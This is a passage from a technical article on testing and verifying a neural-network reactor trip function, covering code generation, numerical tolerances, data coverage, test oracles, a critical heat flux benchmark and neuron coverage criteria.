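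Developers can generate many of these tests automatically. *Sionnx* (2019) describes a tool that creates unit tests for each operation in ONNX, a file format for moving networks between programs. The tool uses rules about permitted data types, dimensions and ranges of values. For example, inputs to the arcsine operation must be between −1 and 1.

Tests should pay particular attention to invalid inputs. Computers represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is greater or less than a number is false. If a failed flow sensor sends this value to the network, every sum in the first layer becomes "not a number". The check for a negative sum is then false, so the value passes through to the output. The comparison "estimate below 1.3" is also false, so the channel does not trip.

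The standard maximum function in C is no safer. It ignores "not a number" and returns zero, so every neuron in the first layer outputs zero. The network then produces the same plausible estimate whatever the other three sensors read. One unit test would expose either problem if the requirements specify what the channel should do when a sensor fails. One remedy is to reverse the comparison, so that the channel trips unless the estimate is at least 1.3. This works only if the invalid value reaches the comparison, so the scaling unit should also check that each sensor value is valid and within range.

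### From a trained network to C code

Developers usually train networks with large libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a collection of networks for evaluating software verification tools, uses plain C instead, on the grounds that the libraries mix languages in an opaque way that does not suit automated code verification.

ACETONE is a research tool that produces such C code for safety-critical systems. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed it so that the program computes the same thing as the trained feed-forward network and its running time can be analysed. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the generated program works through the layers in order and stores each result in memory that it reserves in advance. A tester can therefore work out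 how much memory the program uses without running it. The 369 weights in the example take up 1,476 bytes at four bytes each.

ACETONE can read a network from an ONNX file, which then serves as the specification for the generated code, but the format has weaknesses in that role. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of the ONNX operations, with 149 additions and 217 updates, so test records need to identify the version. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) found in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that some definitions lack critical details. ONNX also does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. For example, an eight-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so a program that adds 1 to 127 might return either −128 or 127.

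According to Valot and colleagues, a working group called SONNX has begun a safety-related profile of ONNX that would define the operations more rigorously. In September 2025 there was no finished profile to judge. The network in the example would gain little from the profile because it needs only multiplication, addition and ReLU, but networks with more complicated operations would gain more.

Converting the trained networks to C code was not fully automatic either. Valot and colleagues always had to alter the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. They also had to rebuild one of their two networks by hand in another design tool, because neither generator they used could handle it. Each manual step can introduce a mistake, so it is important to compare the finished program with the trained network.

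### Why the deployed network gives slightly different numbers

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The differences inside a small network are usually far smaller, but they arise in the same way when the code adds a neuron's products in a different order.

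The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can also change the result. Some processors keep extra digits in their registers and lose them when the compiler moves a value to memory. Others can multiply and add in one step, which rounds once instead of twice. A new compiler version or a different optimisation setting can therefore change the output even if the source code stays the same.

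On parallel hardware, the same sensor values may give slightly different estimates from one run to the next if several processors add their partial sums in whatever order they finish. That would conflict with the NRC's call for repeatable outputs. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues avoid this variation by fixing in advance which core runs each layer and keeping each layer's code sequential.

In a test, these effects appear as small disagreements between the trained network and the plant's program. Suppose the trained network estimates 1.3000002 and the plant's program estimates 1.2999998. Only the plant's program trips, although the difference has no physical significance. A test that required identical trip decisions would fail, so the tester should compare the estimates instead and allow a small tolerance. Most programming mistakes, such as a missing bias, produce much larger differences. The test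 also has to run the compiled program on the plant's own type of processor, since a desktop computer may round differently.

### How much difference to allow

Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the accuracy requirement. Suppose the estimate must stay within 0.10 of the physics calculation, and the trained network's largest error on the test cases is 0.08. The deployed program may then differ from the trained network by at most 0.02, because

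|correct − deployed| ≤ |correct − trained| + |trained − deployed|.

The tester can compare the trained and deployed networks without knowing the correct output, so the comparison can cover far more test cases than the physics calculation could. With 100 values for each of the four inputs, there are 100 million combinations. At 3,000 runs per second, the plant's processor would finish them in a little over nine hours.

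The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research agency ONERA, applied the method to two helicopter networks. One estimates the aircraft's weight. The other calculates loads on the aircraft and has three layers with ReLU, much like the invented example. The tolerances were 0.008 and 0.015 respectively, and the largest differences from the trained networks were:

| Number format | Weight estimator | Loads network |
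|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Standard 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Valot and colleagues accepted the 32-bit and 16-bit versions shown here and rejected the 12-bit and 10-bit ones. However, their tolerances appear too generous. Both come from an accuracy measure based on squared errors, and the formula for that measure uses the average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. For example, two cases with errors of +0.10 and −0.10 have an average error of zero and a mean squared error of 0.0100. If deployment moves each result a further 0.02 away from the correct answer, the mean squared error rises to 0.0144, but the formula gives only 0.0104.

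Replacing the average signed error with the average absolute error gives a valid limit. With the published figures, both tolerances then shrink to about 0.003. The 32-bit programs still pass by a factor of several thousand, but the 16-bit floating-point weight estimator becomes borderline. For a network as small as the one in the example, there is little reason to use fewer than 32 bits.

The comparison also covered only the test data, 4,288 samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the loads network. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough and suggest that future work could prove the limit.

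### Execution time

The developer also needs the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take for any input, because a correct estimate is useless if it arrives too late. This time is easier to find for a feed-forward network than for most programs. The network in the example performs the same 336 multiplications every time, and only the lines after the "if" vary. Even at 100 processor cycles each, the multiplications take 33,600 cycles, or about a third of a millisecond on a processor that runs 100 million cycles per second.

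That is a rough estimate and cannot replace an analysis of the compiled program. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, argue that timing measurements provide weak guarantees at best, because the slowest case may not occur during the test. They translate networks into C that uses only simple constructs, so existing tools can calculate a limit on the running time from the program itself.

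Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated such limits for a much larger image-recognition network. The total was 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four, a gain of only 8 per cent. Two early layers account for 83 per cent of the single-core total, and their work could not be divided among the four cores. Measurements on a real four-core processor also showed a gain of 8 per cent.

Those measurements do not confirm the calculated limits, because the analysis tool did not support the processor used in the experiment and the researchers analysed a different one. They also added a margin for delays when cores compete for memory, without analysing the delays in detail. One layer usually took about 500,000 cycles but took far longer in one of ten runs. A tester who stopped after the first few runs might have missed the slow one. Running a small trip network on a single core can avoid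 much of this difficulty.

### What the aviation studies achieved

DO-178C divides software into five levels by the consequences of failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) treat a trained network as "low-level requirements", the detailed instructions from which a programmer writes code. Nobody can trace those instructions back to a stated purpose, but Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the researchers conclude that a network can meet every applicable Level D objective.

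Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* then applies the approach to a system that detects airport signs in camera images. The network achieved an average precision above 99 per cent against a requirement of 95 per cent. The data consisted of 500 simulated images, 30 per cent of them for testing, and about 50 real ones. All the testing took place on a desktop computer, so it gives little evidence about the deployed program. The Level D argument would not help a reactor trip function, since a failure there could have consequences much closer to Level A.

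*Runway Sign Classifier*, a later study by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, aimed for Level C. It used two networks with different designs, training images and programming languages, and a monitor that blocked the output when the networks disagreed. Of the 23 objectives in the analysis, the team met 14 directly. For four that called for testing the executable program, the team tested the trained networks instead. It justified the other five, including statement coverage, by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. The team said back-to-back testing, which compares the finished program with the trained network, would be suitable, but did not carry it out.

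Two different networks could also reduce the risk of common-cause failure in a reactor, but the monitor would have to be redesigned. The study set its threshold so that the system's output would be available more than 95 per cent of the time. A sign detector can give no output when its networks disagree, but a trip channel that did the same could leave the reactor running in an accident, so disagreement would have to count as a vote to trip. If the networks disagreed close to 5 per cent of the time, the plant could shut down repeatedly without need.

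### Training software as a tool

A mistake in the training software can cause errors in the network's weights. Aviation has standards for checking tools that could introduce errors in this way. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the criteria in these standards to software that trains networks and software that manages their data.

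The software that manages data probably needs stricter control than the training program. If the training program stops too early, the network's errors will be larger, and a good set of tests should reveal them. But if a data preparation script silently drops every case with low coolant flow, and the same script prepares the test data, the network can pass without being tested at low flow. Preparing the test data with separately written software would make that mistake much easier to catch.

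## Writing testable requirements and finding the correct answers

A neural network's training cases take the place of the detailed design that a programmer would follow. A script that drops every case with low coolant flow therefore leaves a gap in the design as well as in the tests.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.171, the tests must cover everything essential to the safety determination, including "associated data characteristics." For the conventional trip unit, these would include the units and permitted range of the pressure. For a network, they should also include which conditions the training cases cover, how accurate the cases are and where they came from. The NRC wrote the phrase in 1997 with ordinary software in mind, so applying it to training data extends the guide, but it serves the same purpose.

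### Defining the operating domain

The developer should derive the operating domain from the accidents that the channel has to detect. Plant records are a poor starting point because they mostly describe steady operation. For the invented network, the domain might look like this, with flow and heat flux as percentages of their full-power values:

| Input | Normal value | Range | Why the range extends beyond normal operation |
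|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 15.5 MPa | 10 to 18 MPa | A valve that sticks open lets the pressure fall |
| Coolant flow | 100% | 10 to 110% | The flow drops when pumps stop |
| Inlet temperature | 290 °C | 250 to 325 °C | The water returns hotter if the steam generators remove less heat |
| Heat flux | 100% | 30 to 130% | The power rises if control rods move out of the core |

The range for heat flux starts at 30 per cent because the DNBR grows without limit as the heat flux approaches zero. A network could not learn to estimate an infinite ratio, and the fuel is rarely in danger at such low power.

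The developer also has to record which combinations of values are possible. At 10 megapascals, water boils at about 311 °C, so an inlet temperature of 320 °C is outside the domain at that pressure even though each value is within its own range.

Kaizer (2015) calls the corresponding region for an empirical model its application domain. He notes that reactor safety analyses commonly assume that a critical heat flux model predicts consistently throughout this domain. If it does not, an average error can be misleading. If a network is off by 0.03 in 9,900 cases and by 0.50 in the other 100, its average error is still below 0.04. The 100 bad cases might all describe the same accident, so the accuracy requirement has to apply to each part of the domain separately.

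Data requirements specify how many cases each part needs and how good they must be. For example, the developer might require 20 cases for each combination of conditions and more where the ratio is between 1.0 and 1.6, because errors there can change the trip decision. The developer should also record which version of the physics calculation produced each case.

### Counting combinations of inputs

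If the developer divides each input's range into five bands, the four inputs have 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations of bands. A less demanding criterion considers only two inputs at a time. Four inputs form six pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 150.

This approach is called combinatorial or *t*-way coverage, where *t* is the number of inputs considered together. A set of cases has full *t*-way coverage if, for every choice of *t* inputs, it includes every combination of their bands:

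| Inputs considered together | Combinations to cover | Fewest cases that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 150 | 25 |
| 3 | 500 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 |

Twenty-five cases can cover 150 pairs because each case covers six. A tester can build such a set by numbering the bands from 0 to 4 and taking all 25 combinations of pressure and flow. The inlet temperature number is the sum of the pressure and flow numbers, and the heat flux number is the pressure number plus twice the flow number. If a total is 5 or more, the tester divides it by 5 and uses the remainder. Any two of the four band numbers then determine the other two, so every pair appears exactly once.

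Testers use pairs for ordinary software because many faults appear whenever one or two inputs have particular values. But a network's error can depend on all four inputs together, and the 25 cases leave 600 of the 625 combinations untested. Full coverage is the better choice for the example because it is feasible to calculate all the cases. At 20 cases per combination, the developer needs 12,500 cases. If each takes ten minutes to calculate, 100 computers can finish in less than a day.

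With 20 inputs, however, there would be about 95 trillion full combinations but only 4,750 pairs. The developer would have to test only pairs or triples and rely more on other evidence.

### How gaps in the data appear

Suppose that the developer has 10,000 training cases and counts them by flow and heat flux:

| Flow | Heat flux 30–50% | 50–70% | 70–90% | 90–110% | 110–130% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
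| 10–30% | 640 | 210 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30–50% | 380 | 420 | 160 | 30 | 0 |
| 50–70% | 210 | 450 | 520 | 240 | 20 |
| 70–90% | 120 | 380 | 760 | 690 | 110 |
| 90–110% | 150 | 340 | 980 | 2,750 | 400 |

Each band of flow contains at least 890 cases and each band of heat flux at least 530, so checking one input at a time reveals no gap. However, three pairs of bands are empty. If the other 147 pairs all contain cases, the developer can report 98 per cent pair coverage without having tested the channel on pumps that have stopped or slowed while the fuel is still producing full heat, which is one of the main accidents it has to detect.

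The developer can fill the gap by running the physics calculation for those conditions. If a combination is physically impossible, the developer can document why and leave it empty. The developer can also remove a combination from the domain and make the channel trip whenever it occurs. This is sensible for very low flow at full heat, because the reactor should shut down anyway and a precise estimate of the margin is unnecessary.

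Wide bands can hide smaller gaps. All 640 cases in the first cell might have a flow close to 30 per cent, so that the network was never trained on a flow of 12 per cent. Ten bands per input would expose such a gap, but would increase the number of full combinations from 625 to 10,000.

### Four properties for the neural trip function

The weights change every time the developer retrains the network, so the requirements should describe behaviour that any acceptable set of weights must produce. Four properties would cover most of what the trip function needs:

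| Property | Requirement | Does a test need the correct ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited error | The estimate is at most 0.10 above the correct ratio and at most 0.20 below it | Yes |
| Response to heat flux | If the other inputs stay the same, more heat flux never raises the estimate | No |
| Stability | Where the estimate is below 2, changing every input by up to 0.2 per cent of its range moves the estimate by at most 0.05 | No |
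| Behaviour outside the domain | The channel trips, except that it treats a heat flux below 30 per cent as 30 per cent | No |

The limits on error are unequal because an estimate that is too high can prevent a necessary trip, while an estimate that is too low causes an unnecessary trip. The earlier requirement allowed an error of 0.10 in either direction. Allowing more error on the low side lets the developer train the network to underestimate slightly.

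The ratio falls as heat flux rises. More heat flux increases the denominator, and it also warms the coolant, which generally lowers the critical heat flux in the numerator. Engineers call a response that always goes in one direction monotonic. Requiring a monotonic response to pressure would be a mistake, because the critical heat flux rises with pressure in some conditions and falls in others. The developer has to check that each rule is true of the reactor before requiring the network to follow it.

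The stability requirement deals with sensor noise. A network's output could stay within its error limits and still jump by 0.3 between two almost identical inputs, from 0.20 too low to 0.10 too high. Near the setpoint, ordinary noise would then make the trip signal switch on and off repeatedly.

None of these properties is enough alone. A network that always outputs 5 satisfies the requirements for heat flux and stability but never trips inside the domain. One that always outputs 1 violates only the lower limit on error but trips constantly. Tests can find violations of any of the four properties, but only a proof can show that there are none anywhere in the domain.

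### Recognising inputs outside the domain

To satisfy the fourth requirement, the channel has to detect when an input is outside the domain. The simplest method is to compare each value with its limits. This would reject a pressure of 9 megapascals, but it would accept a flow of 20 per cent combined with a heat flux of 105 per cent, because each value is within its limits.

A more thorough method uses the convex hull of the training cases, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The hull excludes the empty corner in the table above, but it can still include regions with no training cases, such as the space between two separate groups of cases.

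Measuring the distance to the nearest training case can find such holes, but comparing an input with 12,500 stored cases takes about 50,000 multiplications, roughly 150 times as many as running the network. For four inputs, a table with a yes or no for each of the 625 combinations of bands would find many of the same holes. The channel would look up the current combination and trip if the entry was no. A reviewer could read the whole table, and a tester could check every entry.

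Tripping is usually the safe response, but it is not always practical. Heat flux is low every time a reactor starts up, and a channel that tripped whenever it was below 30 per cent would prevent the plant from reaching full power. Replacing the actual value with 30 per cent avoids this, and is also cautious because the higher heat flux makes the estimated margin smaller than the real one.

### When nobody knows the correct answer

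Only the limit on error requires a test oracle, which is a source of correct answers. For the conventional trip unit, the oracle is the written rule, which a person can apply in a few seconds, but nobody can work out a DNBR that way.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if finding the correct output is too difficult in practice. Her examples included programs written to find an answer that nobody has yet. She also discussed ways to test such programs, including a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program written independently to do the same job. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the two can also agree because they contain the same mistake.

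The detailed physics calculation is a kind of pseudo-oracle for the neural trip function, but it lacks the independence Weyuker wanted, because the network learned from that calculation and will tend to reproduce its mistakes.

### Experiments, physics codes and metamorphic tests

Experiments come closest to providing the correct answer. Researchers heat a tube or a bundle of rods until boiling breaks down, and record the heat flux at which it happens. These tests are expensive, so they cover only some designs and conditions. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* that the measurement uncertainties can be significant.

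A validated thermal-hydraulic code can supply many more cases. It calculates the flow, pressure and temperature of the coolant throughout the core, and engineers validate it by comparing its results with experiments. But it needs a model of the critical heat flux, usually a formula or table fitted to measurements. The 2025 paper *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* puts machine-learning models into one such code, CTF. A code used as an oracle for a neural network could therefore contain another neural network.

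The developer should examine the critical heat flux model inside the code as carefully as it examines the network. The NRC's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, released for comment in 2019, describes the agency's past practice and its staff's experience with such models. A developer could use it to argue for the oracle in terms that reviewers already know.

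Metamorphic tests check relations between two or more outputs, so the tester does not need to know the correct answer. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998. The simplest test here raises the heat flux, leaves everything else the same, and checks that the estimate does not rise.

A stronger test uses the error limits. Suppose the network estimates a ratio of 2.00 at 80 per cent heat flux. Since the estimate may be at most 0.20 too low, the correct ratio is at most 2.20. At 120 per cent, the heat flux is 1.5 times as high, so the correct ratio is at most 2.20 ÷ 1.5 = 1.47, provided that hotter coolant does not raise the critical heat flux. An estimate may be at most 0.10 too high, so the network's estimate at 120 per cent must not exceed 1.57. If the network estimates 1.70, at least one of its two estimates violates the error requirement. The tester can detect this without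 knowing either correct ratio.

Such tests need only the network, so a computer can run millions of them in regions where few physics calculations have been done. But they miss errors that affect all the outputs in the same way. A network that overestimates every ratio by 20 per cent would pass both tests, yet the reactor would not trip until the correct ratio had fallen to 1.08. Only experiments or a separate calculation could reveal this error.

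### How errors in the oracle use up the safety margin

The setpoint of 1.3 is 0.30 above the point where boiling breaks down. Suppose that comparisons with experiments show that the physics code can overestimate the ratio by up to 0.12. The network may overestimate the code's result by another 0.10, and sensor errors may add 0.05. In the worst case, the estimate is too high by

0.12 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.27.

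A margin of 0.03 remains. Suppose a new experiment shows that the code's error can reach 0.18. The total rises to 0.33, so the actual ratio could be 0.97 when the channel reads 1.30. The plant would need a setpoint of at least 1.33, although the network has not changed.

More tests against the same code can make the developer more confident about the network's share of 0.10, but they do not help with the code's share, which depends on experiments. Even a network that reproduced the code perfectly would recover only the 0.10.

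Adding the largest errors assumes that they all occur together. If they were independent, an engineer might instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.16 for the original figures and leaves a margin of 0.14. That would be hard to justify here because the code's critical heat flux model fits less well where measurements are scarce, and the network may have few training cases in the same unusual conditions. The two errors could easily be large together.

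### The data in the critical heat flux benchmark

An international benchmark lets us examine these problems with real data. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), invited participants to use machine learning to predict the critical heat flux, which is the numerator of the DNBR.

The benchmark uses 24,579 measurements that the NRC published. They come from 59 sources and span about 60 years, and Le Corre and colleagues describe them as the largest known public dataset of its kind. All are for water flowing through vertical, evenly heated tubes. The inputs are the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux (how much water flows through each square metre per second) and the outlet quality, which is roughly the share of steam in the water leaving the tube.

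The data cover a wide range for each input, but not every combination of inputs. The heated length, for example, runs from 5 centimetres to 20 metres, but according to the list of sources, all the measurements above 6.05 metres come from a single set of 361, made in tubes about 8 millimetres wide. In the other sets, the diameters range from 2 to 16 millimetres. A developer who checked each input separately would find data for 15-metre tubes and for 12-millimetre tubes, but there are none for a tube with both dimensions.

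The benchmark also had to exclude inputs that together reveal the correct answer. Outlet quality depends on the water's inlet temperature and on how much heit absorbs in the tube, so a simple energy balance gives the heat flux from the quality, the inlet temperature, the flow and the tube's dimensions. A model with all these inputs could score very well without learning anything about when boiling breaks down. Le Corre and colleagues therefore removed the inlet conditions from the data for the final test. A developer of a trip function should check for inputs that reveal the answer in a similar way, because a model that relies on one would fail in the plant if that input was unavailable or had a different meaning there.

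### Errors on held-out data

Le Corre and colleagues included a neural network from earlier research as an example for participants. It has eight hidden layers of ReLU neurons and 8,471 weights, about 23 times as many as the invented network. Its developers trained it on a random 80 per cent of the measurements and held back the rest for testing.

On the held-out measurements, the network had a root mean square error of 13.4 per cent. This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The usual non-neural reference, a lookup table from 2006, had an error of about 36 per cent on the full database. (The specification gives 19.8 per cent, but its labels for the two error measures appear to be swapped, since a root mean square error cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error.)

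The network is clearly better than the table, but its error is still large for a trip function. At a ratio of 1.3, an error of 13.4 per cent is 0.17. On the held-out data, the predictions averaged 1.013 times the measured values, with a standard deviation of 0.123. If the errors follow a bell curve, the network overestimates the critical heat flux by 30 per cent or more in about 1 case in 100. In such a case, boiling would already have broken down at a reading of 1.3. The same calculation for the lookup table gives nearly 1 case in 4. These rates apply to the mix of conditions in the database, which is unlikely to match the mix in reactor accidents.

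The random split probably makes the network look better than it is. Some sources contributed more than a thousand measurements each, so many held-out points have close neighbours from the same equipment in the training data. The benchmark's final test was stricter because it used 560 measurements from four other datasets, and the participants did not see the answers.

Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, presented preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Most were neural networks, and most of the others used decision trees, which divide the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. The best models compared with the lookup table as follows:

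| Data | Measurements | Error of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Public database, including the training data | 24,579 | Three to five times lower |
| New data within the original range | About 310 | Two to three times lower |
| New data from tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | Up to two times lower |
| New data with mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison, because the table does not extend that far |

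The advantage on new data within the original range is good evidence that the models learned something general. But the figures are for the best models, and a developer who chooses the best model after seeing 48 results will tend to overestimate how well it will do next time.

### Behaviour where measurements are missing

The models' errors grew substantially outside the range of the data, as Le Corre and colleagues had expected. Neural networks deteriorated more than decision trees in the wide tubes. To determine whether a new measurement was inside or outside the range, the organisers calculated how much it would enlarge the convex hull of the public data. A measurement that left the hull's volume unchanged counted as inside, and a larger increase meant the model had to extrapolate further.

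The benchmark also included ten "slices", in which one input varies in 15 steps and the others stay the same. These are similar to metamorphic tests, since a reviewer can judge the shape of the curve without a measurement at each point. In one slice, the diameter of a 6-metre tube increases from 2 to 16 millimetres. The lookup table's prediction falls steadily from 1,258 to 445 kilowatts per square metre. The example network's prediction falls from 658 to 305 at 5 millimetres, rises to 450 at 8 millimetres, and changes direction four more times before ending at 439.

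A curve with six reversals is hard to explain physically, but the network's average error did not reveal the reversals. The table's smooth curve is not a reliable oracle either. The table contains values only for 8-millimetre tubes, and a formula adjusts them for other diameters by dividing by the square root of the relative diameter. The adjusted values would therefore fall steadily as diameter increases, even if the real relationship were more complicated. At 5 millimetres, the table's prediction is 2.6 times the network's, and the slice alone is not enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

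Most of the submitted models showed no obvious overfitting, where a model follows its training data so closely that it does badly on other data. But their predictions differed widely where measurements were missing, including at points within the overall range of the data. A trip channel that checked only whether each input was within its limits would accept those points. This is a strong reason to check combinations of inputs as well.

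These results do not yet represent conditions in a reactor, where water flows between bundles of rods and the heating varies along their length. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025) gathers measurements from unevenly heated tubes for the benchmark's second phase. This phase also adds 2,215 measurements from ring-shaped channels, according to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. Participants have until September 2027 to submit predictions for both sets of measurements, and rod bundles will follow. The agency scheduled the full report on the first phase for the end of 2026.

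### Does a fully specified function need a network?

A sceptic could object that these requirements defeat the purpose of using a network. To test the error limits, the developer needs the correct ratio for any input in the domain. A developer who has a method for calculating that ratio could install it in the plant instead of the network.

A physics calculation that takes ten minutes can serve as an oracle during development, but it is too slow to trip a reactor. The network finishes in less than a millisecond, which is part of the reason to use it in operation instead.

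The sceptic could then suggest a lookup table. With 20 values for each of the four inputs, it would have 160,000 entries and take up 640,000 bytes. One hundred computers could calculate the entries in about 11 days, and the plant's software would interpolate between them. A reviewer could check any entry against the physics calculation and easily predict the behaviour between entries. For a function this small, the objection is persuasive, and a developer should have to explain why a table would not work.

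The table becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs at 20 values each, it would need about 10 trillion entries, while a network could still be fairly small. The number of input combinations to test grows just as quickly, so the functions that benefit most from a network are also the hardest to test thoroughly.

More fundamentally, requirements can be complete for safety without specifying one exact function. Suppose the network satisfies the error limits throughout the domain. If the correct ratio is below 1.20, the estimate is below 1.30 and the channel trips. If the correct ratio is 1.50 or more, the estimate is at least 1.30 and the channel does not trip. Between 1.20 and 1.50, either decision is acceptable. Many different networks meet these requirements, and the developer does not need to specify which one training should produce.

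The requirements for heat flux and stability are useful because testers can check them anywhere, including where no one has run the physics calculation needed to check the error limits. If the error limits held everywhere, these requirements would add little to safety.

This argument works only if the four inputs determine the ratio. In a real core, they may not, because the heating can be concentrated near the top or the bottom of the rods. Suppose that two heating patterns produce the same four inputs, but the ratio is 1.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The estimate would have to be at least 1.4 for the first pattern and at most 1.3 for the second, so no network could meet the requirement for both. A network trained on an equal mixture of the two would probably output about 1.4 and fail to trip when the ratio was 1.2. The developer would have to add an input that describes the heating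 pattern or train the network on the worst pattern that the plant allows.

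## Measuring coverage inside the network

Tests drawn from the requirements and the operating domain only partly satisfy Regulatory Guide 1.171, because the applicant is also expected to justify a criterion for covering the program's internal structure. The usual code coverage criteria would be hard to justify for a neural network, because a single input can satisfy all of them. Since 2017, researchers have proposed criteria based on the network's neurons instead of lines of code.

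The wording of the NRC's guide may allow coverage criteria designed for neural networks. The relevant heading is "Coverage of Internal Structure" in the 1997 version and "Coverage of Module Structure" in the 2012 draft, and neither version mentions neural networks. But Standard 1008 counts tables of data as part of a unit, so an applicant could argue that a unit's structure includes its weights. The applicant would then have to show that a gap in coverage under the chosen criterion points to a missing test, and that closing the gap helps to find faults.

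### Neuron coverage by hand

Three neurons are enough to calculate most of the criteria by hand. Let *f* be the coolant flow and *q* the heat flux, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as in the invented network. Neurons A and B form the first layer, and C forms the second:

A = ReLU(*q* − *f*)

B = ReLU(*f* + *q* − 1)

C = ReLU(2A − B + 0.2)

| Test | Flow *f* | Heat flux *q* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
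| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the first of these criteria, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore*. The tester chooses a threshold *t* and calculates

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons).

Test 2 alone reaches 100 per cent coverage with a threshold of 0, but all three tests together reach only 33 per cent with a threshold of 0.5, because C is the only neuron whose output exceeds it. Nothing about the reactor or the network determines which threshold is right.

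The score can also change when the network's behaviour does not. If the developer doubles the weights of A and halves the weight that C applies to A's output, C's output stays the same, as in the earlier example of a rescaled neuron. But A now outputs 0.6 in test 2, so coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 33 to 67 per cent. A threshold of 0 avoids this change, since doubling a number doesn't change its sign.

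### Sections and boundaries

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. The tester first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, then divides that range into *k* equal sections. The *k*-multisection coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

*k*-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) ÷ (*k* × number of neurons).

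Suppose that during training A ranged from 0 to 0.5, B from 0 to 1 and C from 0 to 1.2. With *k* = 4, the three tests reach two sections of each neuron, or 6 out of 12, which is 50 per cent. With *k* = 1,000, they reach 8 out of 3,000, or about 0.3 per cent. The measure is also a poor way to compare individual tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all of them have the same score, because each neuron has one output, which falls in one section.

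Neuron boundary coverage concerns outputs outside the range seen in training. Each neuron has one region above its highest training output and one below its lowest, so the formula is

boundary coverage = (outer regions reached) ÷ (2 × number of neurons).

The three tests score zero. A fourth test with *f* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7 gives A = 0.6 and C = 1.4, both above their training ranges, so the score rises to 2 out of 6. The score can't go above 3 out of 6, because a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero and all three neurons reached zero in training. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and gives 2 out of 3 here.

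That fourth test has 20 per cent flow and 100 per cent heat flux in the invented network's scaling, one of the combinations missing from the training data in the earlier table. If an input from inside the operating domain pushes a neuron past its training range, the developer should check whether the training data has a gap. The measure is useful for finding such gaps, but a high score is an odd goal, because tests inside the domain would rarely reach an outer region if the training data were complete.

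### An analogue of MC/DC

Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. Their sign-sign criterion considers one neuron from each layer at a time. Two tests cover the pair if

- the first neuron switches between off and on,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
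- the second neuron switches too.

Tests 1 and 2 cover the pair A and C, since A and C both switch on while B stays on. Tests 1 and 3 cover B and C, so three tests cover both pairs. The invented network has 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs between its hidden layers. Sun, Huang and Kroening prove that this criterion is stronger than neuron coverage, so it requires more tests.

The criterion is less like MC/DC than it seems, because it can attribute to A a change in C that B could cause alone. In tests 1 and 2, B stays on but falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If A had remained at 0, C's sum would still have risen from −0.2 to 0.1, and C would have switched on. MC/DC avoids this problem in the conventional trip unit because the unit's conditions have only two values, so a condition that doesn't switch doesn't change at all.

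### Surprise and spread

Other criteria compare a test with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in 2019, which measures how unlike the training data a test looks from inside the network. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some neurons tend to rise and fall together:

surprise = √[(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)]

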